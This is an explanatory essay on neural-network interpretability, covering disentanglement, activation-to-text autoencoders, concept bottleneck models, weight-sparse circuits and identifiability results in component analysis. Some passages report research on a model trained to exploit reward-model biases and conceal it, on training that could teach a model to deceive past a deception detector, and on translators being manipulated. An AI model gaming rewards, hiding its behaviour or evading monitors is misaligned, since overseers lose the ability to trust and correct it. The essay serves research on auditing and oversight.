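Suppose three networks look at pictures of a disc, whose brightness b and radius r each take whole values from 0 to 10. Each network has two internal variables:

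| Internal variables | What happens when brightness goes up | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| 2b + 1 and −r | The first rises steadily and the second stays still | Yes |
| b + r and b − r | Both rise | No, because each mixes two concepts |
| S(b) and r, where S scrambles the scale (0 → 7, 1 → 2, 2 → 9, …) | The first jumps up and down and the second stays still | No, because the order is lost |

All three networks hold the same information. In the second, a later layer can compute brightness in one linear step, as half the sum of the two variables. Training on output feedback therefore does little to favor the first network over the second.

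The third network is disentangled, meaning that each variable carries information about at most one underlying property. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition alone. A representation can therefore be disentangled and still be hard to read, although researchers often treat disentanglement as a sign of interpretability.

The definition allows two variables to encode the same concept, as when one gives temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. A broader version allows several variables to jointly encode a group of related concepts, such as the two coordinates of an object's position, if a person can anticipate how the group will change. What people can anticipate depends on their knowledge and mental limits, so Marconato and colleagues suggest testing it in user studies.

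Whether a person can read an internal variable depends on that person's own concepts, so the same variable can be readable for one person and unreadable for another. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Human concepts also don't have to describe the causes of what people see. Most people can judge an apple by its redness without understanding the biological processes that made it ripe.

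Marconato and colleagues' definition gives the sceptics' claim a precise form but does not prove it. They treat human concepts as understandable by definition and take the person's vocabulary as given. Their conditions specify when an existing name carries over to a machine's variable. The definition does not rule out that a person might study an unmatched variable until it became a new concept.

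### Two confounds in the evidence

Sceptics need to explain the many readable features that researchers have found. Most of these features come from language models, which learn from human-written text. Byrnes lists reliance on human concepts as a possible safety advantage of these models, and warns that the kind of system Mayer wants to build might lack it. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is weak evidence that unstructured feedback produces human concepts by itself, because the training text already contained the concept along with its name. The same is true of the autoencoder entries that Yang found responding to particular parts of speech.

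Training a model on human text does not guarantee that it learns human concepts either. Mayer thinks even a language model's internal representations may be weird and alien, though he says he has not looked into it.

This confound does not affect edge detectors in animals reared in darkness, the local filters that Ingrosso and Goldt found, or the circles in modular addition. But researchers already had the concepts of an edge, a local filter and a wave when they examined those systems. A better test would use a field where machines find patterns that people have no words for. Amodei has remarked that patterns in DNA and protein data often give biologists no insight, which somewhat supports the sceptics.

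How researchers identify readable features introduces another bias. They score a feature's label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In an example from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would get the label "city names".

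This procedure favours features that fit a short phrase. Suppose labels predict 600 of 1,000 features well. The other 400 may be noise, or they may track exact regularities for which English has no short phrase, and either kind would score poorly. The 600 successes show that many features match things people can already say, but they provide no evidence about whether people could learn to read the others. A high score can also mislead, because a label may describe only something that usually accompanies what the feature tracks. Šekrst and Geld note that such a label can fail when the data change.

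Some of the selection happens before anyone labels a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers who use a sparse autoencoder are committed to assuming that features are rarely active and correspond to directions. They may adopt such assumptions because they expect them to fit the data or to make the results easier for people to understand. To the extent that the second reason applies, the method favors readable structure from the start.

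These two confounds make the number of labelled features a poor measure of how much of a network people can read, though they don't show that the readable features are illusions. A fairer measure would be how much of the network's performance remains when researchers keep only the features they can name.

### Concepts people could learn

One reply to the sceptics is that human concepts are learned variables too. People acquire "cat" and "tree" largely from experience, and as adults they can call them to mind, explain them and reason with them. A learned model of the world can therefore be readable, at least to the mind that contains it. If people understood a superhuman model as well as they understand their own model of the world, they would gain a great deal of new knowledge.

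People can read only part of their own minds. Most speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and scientists often cannot explain the "research taste" that leads them to a promising problem. Science as a whole is easier to follow because researchers have to pass their results on to one another. A machine limited to steps that people could follow might lose much of its ability. As a rough guess, a readable tenth-generation model might be only as useful as an ordinary sixth-generation one. People's ability to read some of their own concepts also does not show that they could read a machine's, since they have a kind of access to their own concepts that they do not have to anyone else's.

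A more direct reply is that people could understand some concepts they don't hold today. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, people can immediately understand the concepts they share with a machine, and some of the machine's other concepts may become understandable with effort or a good explanation. They call the rest alien concepts, which are effectively impossible to translate into human terms.

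Someone who has never studied trigonometry cannot read the circles in the network trained on modular addition, but could learn to in a few weeks. Chess grandmasters have also learned some concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program. The claim that people can read only what matches their own concepts is therefore too strong if it refers to the concepts they have now. If it also covers every concept they could learn, it is much harder to refute, but it gives little reason to build people's current concepts into a machine.

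Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence if its knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

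They think mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its internal causes, cannot succeed without some version of this principle. Even a perfect decomposition of a network would explain little to anyone if most of the concepts that drive its behaviour were alien. They offer no argument that the principle is true, and leave open how to define the complexity class and measure "most". They were inspired by the universality of computers, any of which can imitate any other given enough time and memory.

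The analogy has an important weakness, because a person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out every multiplication in a large network and still not understand what it was doing. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own account, understanding requires compression, so a person can understand the network only if a much shorter description still predicts its behaviour. Byrnes's doubt about rewriting programs is a doubt that such a description always exists.

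The principle also matters less for modest goals, such as detecting deception with a probe, than for understanding a whole network or learning from it.

### Translating activations into words

Some researchers now train language models to translate a network's internal representations into words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* presents explainer models that answer questions about what a network represents and how those representations affect its output. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-English questions about activations. Oracles trained on varied tasks worked in unfamiliar settings and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

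The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not need questions with known answers, because the model that writes the text (the verbaliser) learns from how well the second model (the reconstructor) can rebuild the activation. Their score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation),

which reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

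The texts carry information that affects what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, the verbaliser's text mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. This steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a hidden code.

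However, the researchers introduced human language into this method. Before the main training, they trained both models on summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each activation. In early experiments without this preparation, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. A penalty also kept the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. The method is therefore weak evidence that feedback on reconstruction alone leads to readable descriptions.

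Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. They imagine a verbaliser that describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The words "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If the claim about softening bad news were replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

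They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the feature had not represented the state, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measurements partly support the criticism. Deleting true claims from a text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so truth has some connection with the score. But false claims on the right topic also helped more than unrelated claims did. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. All these tests concerned claims about the input text,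 which researchers can check more easily than claims about what a model believes or intends.

The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also infer information that the activation does not contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing beyond what the verbaliser could learn from the input text. Good results on such tasks do not show that it is reading the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their basic evaluations.

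Their auditing experiment is harder to dismiss. The target was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system and to conceal this. Auditing agents using the autoencoder could find the root cause of this behaviour without seeing the target's training data. The verbaliser's texts sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which the target had learned about the biases, although the autoencoder's own training data did not include it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the target, so it may have drawn on the same knowledge in its own weights. An auditor may not care where the clue came from, but it is evidence that the activation was readable only if it came from the activation.

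A model that translates activations into words can also leave concepts out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles that fail to report particular concepts after further training. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

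Even the best autoencoder texts leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of this may be noise, and some may be ordinary information that does not fit within the 500-token limit. The rest could be content that English has no words for, but the score cannot separate these possibilities.

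## The case for building human concepts into the model

If people can read a model only where it uses concepts they share, designers can require the model to compute with those concepts. People inspecting the model then start from labels they know. Someone who notices that a named value is wrong can correct it and get a new answer. Safety rules can also refer to "pedestrian" directly, instead of to some entity that probably stands for pedestrians.

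The idea of building human concepts into AI is older than today's neural networks. Earlier AI systems typically stored knowledge as symbols that people could read, and in Cyc, a project that began in 1984, researchers tried to enter common sense by hand. Such systems handled raw perception badly. A computer receives a photograph as a huge grid of numbers, and writing rules to count the palm trees in it is very hard. Newer proposals keep some of the readable vocabulary but use training to link pixels to words.

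### How a concept bottleneck works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a model into two functions. The first turns an input x into a short list of named concept values, c = g(x). The second turns those values into a prediction, y = f(c), and never receives x. In their medical example, x is an X-ray of a knee, c is a list of ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and y is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

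Engineers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer so that it has one unit per concept. They then train it on examples in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the answer, with the loss

L = (error in the prediction) + λ · (error in the concepts),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training. Engineers can also train g on the concept labels first and then train f on its outputs, or train f separately on the true labels. The finished model needs no concept labels for new cases.

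Suppose that f has learned this simple rule, in which each finding has a grade from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.1 + 0.6 · (narrowing) + 0.5 · (bone spurs).

For one X-ray, g gives a narrowing of 1 and bone spurs of 2, so the predicted severity is 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.7. A radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.7. The radiologist also learns that the spurs contributed 1.0 of the original score. Koh and colleagues used a small network for f instead of this simple formula, but the correction works the same way. When they simulated an expert who corrected two findings per X-ray, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

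The correction removes all of the apparent spurs' influence because f receives only the ten findings. A designer might add a direct path from the image to the prediction to capture what the findings miss. That path could respond to the same apparent spurs, so changing their value to 0 would remove only part of their influence. In a network that predicts the concepts alongside the answer but does not use them to produce it, editing a concept does not change the answer.

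Editing a concept's value shows how the model's answer depends on that concept, but the disease may depend on it differently. Koh and colleagues imagine swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could improve its prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not help the joint.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a current version in which each concept detector outputs a probability, for example that a skin lesion has streaks, and a second model uses these probabilities to predict melanoma. A person can correct a probability or edit the image so that the streaks appear or disappear. Editing the image tests both the detector and the second model.

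A concept bottleneck model passes information through a layer of values named after human concepts, but a value may still carry more information than its name describes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these layers do not really confine information.

### The case against explaining models afterwards

One reason to build human concepts into a model is that people may be unable to reliably explain an ordinary one after training. Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, which builds models around named concepts, thinks they cannot. His essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random weights. This destroyed part of what the network had learned, so a sound explanation of its behaviour should have changed. But fifteen methods for highlighting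 the important parts of an image still produced plausible pictures.

Adebayo makes a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders. In experiments by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on measures of interpretability, probing and causal editing. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds also find different sets of features. Adebayo blames the models more than the tools. Ordinary training lets a network represent one concept in several ways, and researchers cannot tell from a tool's output which of them matters. A language model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, for instance, gave nearly perfect directions, although its internal map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads.

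Koh and colleagues compared bottleneck models with probes trained to recover the same concepts from an ordinary network. For the knee findings, the best probe had a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. For attributes of birds, such as wing colour, the error rates were 9 percent for the probe and 3 percent for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, they would not have known how to change one finding inside the ordinary network without disturbing others.

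This evidence favours training with human concepts when people already know which ones they want, but it is weaker support for building them into every model. If the problem is that ordinary training doesn't determine how a model is organised internally, a constraint that uses no human concepts might also help. The failures of particular tools also don't rule out all explanation after training. For example, the experiment that replaced a Texas feature with a California one changed the model's answer in the way the features' descriptions implied.

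### How much the designer fixes

Proposals for readable models differ in how much they settle before training:

| What the designer fixes | What training still decides | What a person knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the form, such as few connections | What each unit represents | That each unit interacts with few others |
| The place where something is stored | How that place encodes it | Where to look for a topic |
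| A set of named concepts | How to detect them and what follows from them | What each named variable should represent |
| Statements in a language | Which statements to store, and sometimes what the words mean | How the parts of a statement fit together |

Making a network sparse constrains only its form, so people still have to work out what its parts represent. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI presents language models in which most weights are zero. Gao explains that most features in these models are therefore not connected to one another. This differs from the sparsity in an autoencoder, where each feature is active only occasionally. The researchers trained the models on Python code and picked simple tasks by hand. For each task, they cut the model down to the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform it.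 According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, bigger and sparser models were increasingly capable and had increasingly simple circuits.

Another approach is to decide in advance where the model stores knowledge. A commenter on John Wentworth's dialogue *Why not just train for interpretability* (November 2025) suggests tagging the training data by topic and activating only a shared base and the matching components on each example. Inactive components do not affect the loss, so their gradients are zero and the update leaves them unchanged. Facts about small towns in New Jersey would collect in a few components, which the system could skip when writing Python. A person would know where to look for those facts, but might find the components no easier to understand than before.

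A proposal for "inherently interpretable architectures" describes systems built from modules that each have a specific function. Such a system computes directly in a structure such as a graph, which people can inspect without a second AI system to translate it. The proposers worry that a translator could be manipulated into giving a false account. They concede that some reformatting may be unavoidable, and that a system restricted to human language might lack flexibility or precision. They also recommend that researchers start with a small system they understand, enlarge it slightly, and predict what it will learn and how quickly. If the prediction fails, the researchers should return to the theory before enlarging the system further.

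Guide Labs uses named concepts on a much larger scale than Koh and colleagues did. Its language model, Steerling-8B, splits every prediction into contributions from about 33,000 supervised concepts, about 100,000 concepts that it discovered during training, and a residual with no named concepts. An automated system labels the training data with the supervised concepts. The discovered concepts include British spelling, broken text encoding and a single representation of "you" across six languages. Since these had no labels in advance, someone had to identify them after training. Even a model designed around human concepts therefore learns many of its concepts without labels.

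Eric Drexler's quasilinguistic neural representations build in a way of combining concepts more than the concepts themselves. Drexler starts from the structure of a sentence and replaces its words with vectors and its grammatical tree with a more general graph. For "the dog bit the postman", one node might hold a vector that describes this particular dog in far more detail than the word "dog" does, and a link would mark the dog as the one that bit. Training determines the vectors and graphs. An AI system would keep them in an external store and retrieve them by similarity.

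Drexler expects such stores to be useful whether or not anyone wants to read them. He finds it implausible that adjusting a trillion weights is the best way to remember the 824th digit of pi. An external store could record a fact after a single encounter, and many systems could share the store. Correcting it would resemble editing a set of statements, and the correction would reach every system that used it. Drexler hopes that the format will encourage separate, meaningful parts but does not promise full translation into English. In the worst plausible case, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules but could not understand most of what it recorded about them.

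Critics of this plan argue that if an unrestricted system needs complicated, unfamiliar structure to perform well, and a restricted one performs equally well, the same structure may have moved into the parts that nobody restricted. Drexler answers that the distribution of memory and computing power affects where knowledge ends up. A system with only the resources its task requires, plus access to a large shared store, has less room to hold all its knowledge internally. This makes the design more plausible but does not guarantee that the shared entries will be readable.

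*Research Agenda*, a plan for synthesising world-models that are separate from any agent, sets a more demanding goal. Its world-model would be written in a symbolic language, with a hierarchy that people could navigate from the top down. Reading it would be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which would be a lot of work, but of a kind people already know how to do.

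### Guiding training without fixing the vocabulary

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes "intentional design", which uses interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each example. Goodfire rejects hard-wired human heuristics and wants to leave the model's general form unchanged. People would choose among the changes that an example would cause.

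Suppose a language model trains on a text that does basic maths in the style of a pirate. It will get better at maths and also start to talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire takes the gradient at each token and compares it with the directions of a sparse autoencoder's features. The score for feature i is

sᵢ = average over tokens of aᵢ · (dᵢ · ∇L),

where aᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations. In Goodfire's example, the affected features included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A person could then say "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and an algorithm would block the corresponding changes.

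Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work, because the model still learns to talk like a pirate by another route. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but so far they mostly handle fairly simple behaviours. The method also needs feature labels that correctly describe what an update will change, so it has the same weaknesses that Adebayo finds in explanations produced after training.

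Another risk is that training will make the tool used to guide it unreliable. A model rewarded for a low reading on a deception detector might learn to deceive in ways that the detector misses. A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that optimisation against any such technique eventually degrades it. Goodfire replies with an experiment on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The reward came from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, so training could not alter the activations that the probe read. The method reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model. Goodfire also suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing, but acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that tools with the same assumptions may miss the same problems.

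### The objection that designers are guessing

Wentworth's dialogue challenges the assumption that designers can choose a readable structure in advance. Its first speaker suggests decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, or a mixture of many such trees. Wentworth replies that people have already tried these mixtures, called random forests, which were popular in the 2000s. They performed poorly by today's standards, and although people could find readable pieces in them, the whole was about as hard to understand as today's networks.

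The speaker then offers to adjust the design. Wentworth compares this to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city, getting it completely wrong, and then altering it, still without looking. He thinks the world has a preferred ontology, a set of things and properties into which it naturally divides, and that a network trained on the world divides in much the same way. People have to discover those divisions by studying the world or trained networks, not by picking a structure because it looks tidy.

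A second speaker makes the better-informed suggestion of rewarding sparsity. Much of the world is sparse, in that most things do not directly affect most others. Wentworth accepts this but denies that it supports the details of any particular method. A common penalty, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute sizes of the activations. Sparsity in the world does not show that this is the right penalty, or that this architecture's activations are what should be sparse. If the designer adds a clustering step and a second penalty on the weights, those choices need evidence too.

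The second speaker answers that a rough guess might be close enough to improve by trial and error. Wentworth's reply, which is central to his argument, is that when the guess is wrong, the model just looks like a mess and the designer learns only "the single bit that you didn't get it".

Suppose a design involves 20 independent yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible designs produces a readable model. Each failed design would rule out less than a millionth of the possibilities. If readability instead improved a little with every correct choice, the designer could change one choice at a time, keep the improvements, and reach the readable design in about 20 changes. The dispute is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

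Wentworth is open to readable structure in principle. He thinks that the world factors cleanly to a remarkable extent, and that designers could build in the right structure if they already had the textbook of the future. His objection also matters less for tasks that people have defined than for a general model of the world, which has no such definition. For example, doctors grade arthritis by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints, so a model that uses those findings is following the definition of the grade.

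### Partial progress and correct constraints

In the comments, leogao argues that readability improves step by step. Sparse autoencoders rely only on the crude assumption that the right features are rarely active, yet their features seem closer to meaningful units than neurons do. If designers had to get nearly everything right before readability improved, the autoencoders should have found sparse but meaningless features. Making the connections sparse adds a second crude assumption, and behaviours that once required a huge, tangled set of autoencoder features now have simple circuits.

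More recent evidence complicates the first part of this reply. If random autoencoders match trained ones, some of the apparent progress may come from how researchers score features. Neurons may also have been a better starting point than leogao assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, and the loss rose by just 2.9 percent. This reduces the advantage of autoencoders over neurons, but it fits the guess that useful activity is sparse.

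*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a different challenge, which is that the simple circuits may not show how the model actually works. A commenter on it explains how removing parts of a model can mislead. Suppose one part adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the remaining circuit looks complete even though the model was using both parts. In a large network, a search for the smallest circuit can exploit many such cancellations. The commenter therefore recommends removing parts at random and to varying degrees, which makes errors less likely to cancel.

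A weak constraint leaves a network almost as messy as before, a strong one can severely reduce its capability, and useful levels of sparsity currently make training perhaps 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. In another reply to Wentworth, a commenter argues that a constraint hurts performance only if it obstructs the search for the right ontology. A constraint that captured part of that ontology would narrow the search and make the model both more readable and more capable. The commenter also warns that capability might rise before people understood the models well enough to make them safe.

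Koh and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which correct concepts help. Suppose the target depends linearly on k concepts, which in turn depend linearly on d input numbers. With a great deal of data, training through the concepts changes the excess error, meaning the error above the best achievable, by a factor of at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the noise in the target and σ_C² is the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a target noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the factor is 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, it is about one half. The calculation assumes that the concepts are the right ones, so it supports the claim about correct constraints but gives no help in finding them.

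A commenter who spent months making a DNA model more readable reports evidence for both sides. The two strands of DNA carry matching information, and models with this symmetry built in trained far more quickly than models without it. The commenter had also hoped to find one neuron for each of two known 22-base-pair DNA patterns, but training produced groups of neurons that each responded at a single position within a pattern. The model handled the patterns well even though neither had its own direction, and the commenter could not have predicted this arrangement.

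## Whether the data or the designer picks the axes

The directions in the DNA model were not the ones the commenter had hoped for. One way to test what determines a network's directions is to rotate the data or the activation function and see whether the learned directions turn with it. If they turn with the data, they come from the data, and if they turn with the activation function, they come from the designer's choice of that function.

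### Rotations that leave the error unchanged

An autoencoder compresses its input into a hidden layer and then rebuilds the input from that layer. In the simplest kind, which has no activation function, the hidden layer is h = W₁x and the reconstruction is x̂ = W₂h. Let O be any rotation. If an engineer replaces W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂O⁻¹, the reconstruction becomes

W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is the same as before. The error stays the same on every input, but the hidden units now hold different numbers. If two units had the values 3 and 1 for some photograph, a rotation of 45 degrees turns them into 2.83 and −1.41. A unit that used to track brightness now tracks a mixture of brightness and whatever its neighbour tracked.

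Training on the reconstruction error cannot favour either version. Adding ordinary weight decay does not change this, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which a rotation preserves. Training determines which information the layer as a whole keeps, but a single unit in such a network has no meaning by itself.

Statisticians have long faced this problem in factor analysis, which explains measurements such as test scores by a few hidden factors. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review what statisticians have learned since. A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always predict different data. They give a simulated coin as a counterexample. The computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends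 only on μ/σ, so no number of flips can distinguish a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 from a mean of 2 and a spread of 4. Similarly, the data can't determine the rotation of a linear autoencoder.

### What a cubic term can detect

Take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Together they give four equally likely points, the corners of a square. Someone who looks at the data along a direction at angle θ sees the single number

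y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ.

The variance of y is 1 at every angle. Excess kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers, does depend on the angle. It is E[y⁴]/E[y²]² − 3, where E means the average. The 3 makes it zero for a Gaussian distribution, the standard bell curve. For these sources it works out as −2 + sin² 2θ:

| Direction | Values of y | Variance | Excess kurtosis | Excess kurtosis if the sources were Gaussian |
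|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (a source axis) | ±1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 22.5° | ±1.31, ±0.54 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 45° (a diagonal) | ±1.41, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables are, which is the idea behind the central limit theorem. The source axes are therefore the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. Two Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud instead of a square, so the shape of the data doesn't show where the axes are.

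A learning rule that depends only on covariances behaves the same on the square as on the round cloud. Suppose a unit computes y = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ and strengthens each weight in proportion to the average of y times its input, as in the simplest form of Hebb's rule. That average equals wᵢ, so both weights grow in the same proportion and the weight vector keeps its initial direction.

Replacing y with y³ changes this. If the weights have total length 1, the average becomes

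E[y³sᵢ] = 3wᵢ − 2wᵢ³,

where the −2 is the excess kurtosis of the sources. For Gaussian sources the second term vanishes, and the cubic rule finds no more than the linear one did. Now let the rule subtract this average, in small steps, and rescale the weights to length 1 after each step. The 3wᵢ part shrinks both weights by the same percentage, so the rescaling cancels it. What remains is an addition proportional to wᵢ³. From a start of (0.8, 0.6), the first weight is 1.33 times the second but receives 2.4 times as much. It pulls ahead until the weights reach (1, 0), much as the leader does in the competition model when suppression is strong. From (0.6, 0.8), the unit would settle on the other source.

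This rule has no built-in preferred direction, because it treats y the same way wherever w points. If the data were rotated, the solution would rotate with them. The data therefore narrow the possible directions from a full circle to the source axes, and where w happens to start determines which axis is selected. Only this last selection is spontaneous symmetry breaking in the strict sense.

The designer still has to choose the sign of the cubic term to suit the data. A rule that added the average instead of subtracting it would settle on a diagonal. Adding is correct for sources with positive excess kurtosis, whose values are usually near zero and occasionally very large. An algorithm can avoid the choice by pushing excess kurtosis away from zero in whichever direction is available.

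Ingrosso and Goldt's control experiment, in which Gaussian images produced no local filters, fits this account.

### Mixtures that data alone cannot undo

The square is a small case of a general theorem. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that n hidden sources s produce n measurements x = As, where A is an unknown matrix. People typically use it to separate signals mixed together in several recordings. With ten sources, A has 100 unknown entries, but the ten measurements have only 55 variances and covariances, too few to determine A. The theorem also assumes that the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and A is invertible. Under these conditions, any linear unmixing whose outputs are independent recovers the sources, except for their order, scale and sign. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s.

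These leftovers do little to hinder someone trying to read a network. It makes no difference whether the unit for brightness is number 4 or number 9, or whether its value rises or falls as brightness increases. An arbitrary rotation is much worse because it leaves no unit for brightness.

The guarantee disappears if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. Darmois gave a construction for this too, in 1952. For example, people's heights and weights are clearly related, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so height and percentile are independent, and together they still determine the weight. They could therefore be the two hidden sources. However, we could also start with height plus weight, or almost any other combination, and construct a second variable independent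 of it in the same way. Independence alone therefore cannot identify the real pair, however non-Gaussian the real sources are.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this for unsupervised learning, in which the system sees only the data and no labels. For any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, there are infinitely many ways to convert them into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

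Suppose, for example, that the disc's brightness and radius vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. We can convert each value to the bell-curve score with the same rank, rotate the pair of scores by 45 degrees, and convert the results back. A disc with brightness 0.9 and radius 0.9 gets the new values 0.97 and 0.50. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread, and a suitable generator would produce the same pictures from them with the same frequencies. A method given only the pictures therefore cannot tell the two descriptions apart, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

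Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. They compared six methods that push models towards independent factors, testing each at six strengths, with 50 random starts at each strength. The random start and the strength setting mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers also could not identify the well-disentangled models without using the true factors as labels. These results weigh against the idea that a general preference for independence will produce readable variables.

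The theorem covers arbitrary data, however, and real data are not arbitrary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may converge on the right solution because of their inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The theorem rules out getting the right factors from the data without any such assumptions about the model and the data.

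Researchers have since found several assumptions that are enough to identify the sources. One is that the sources have structure in time. If two sources are independent, the present value of one is also independent of the past values of the other, which provides many more ways to rule out a false pair. Another is that an extra variable is observed, such as a time segment, class label or experimental condition. In its review of earlier theorems, the 2026 paper *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* describes how such a variable can make the sources identifiable if it changes their distributions in sufficiently varied ways.

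The disc example shows why such a variable helps. Suppose that in a second batch of pictures the bell-curve scores for brightness have a variance of 4 instead of 1. Brightness and radius are still independent, but the two rotated scores now have a correlation of magnitude 0.6, so the false description that fit the first batch no longer works.

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume that the mixing has a sparse structure instead of using an extra variable. They prove that under certain versions of this assumption, the sources can be recovered up to order and a separate, possibly non-linear, rescaling of each. The assumption is a precise counterpart of the guess that most things do not directly affect most others, so a designer who relies on that guess is assuming something about the world.

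### What classification adds

Class labels are among the extra variables that can help, so a network trained to classify might recover hidden factors without being given them. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that it does under certain conditions. Each class must have a centre on a sphere, with the factors of its members scattered evenly around that centre, and there must be enough classes, sufficiently spread out. The function that turns the factors into inputs can be unknown and complicated, but it must not lose information. If training then reaches the lowest possible value of the usual classification loss, the last hidden layer is a linear function of the true factors.

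The argument is short once one thinks in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of how much more likely one class is than another. In this world, the true log-odds between classes j and k are a linear function of the factors z. The network computes its own log-odds as a linear function of its last hidden layer h. If its probabilities are exactly right, the two agree for every pair of classes:

(uⱼ − uₖ) · h(z) = (wⱼ − wₖ) · z,

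where the u's are the network's output weights and the w's describe the true classes. Each pair of classes gives one linear equation for h. With enough varied classes, the equations leave h no room to bend.

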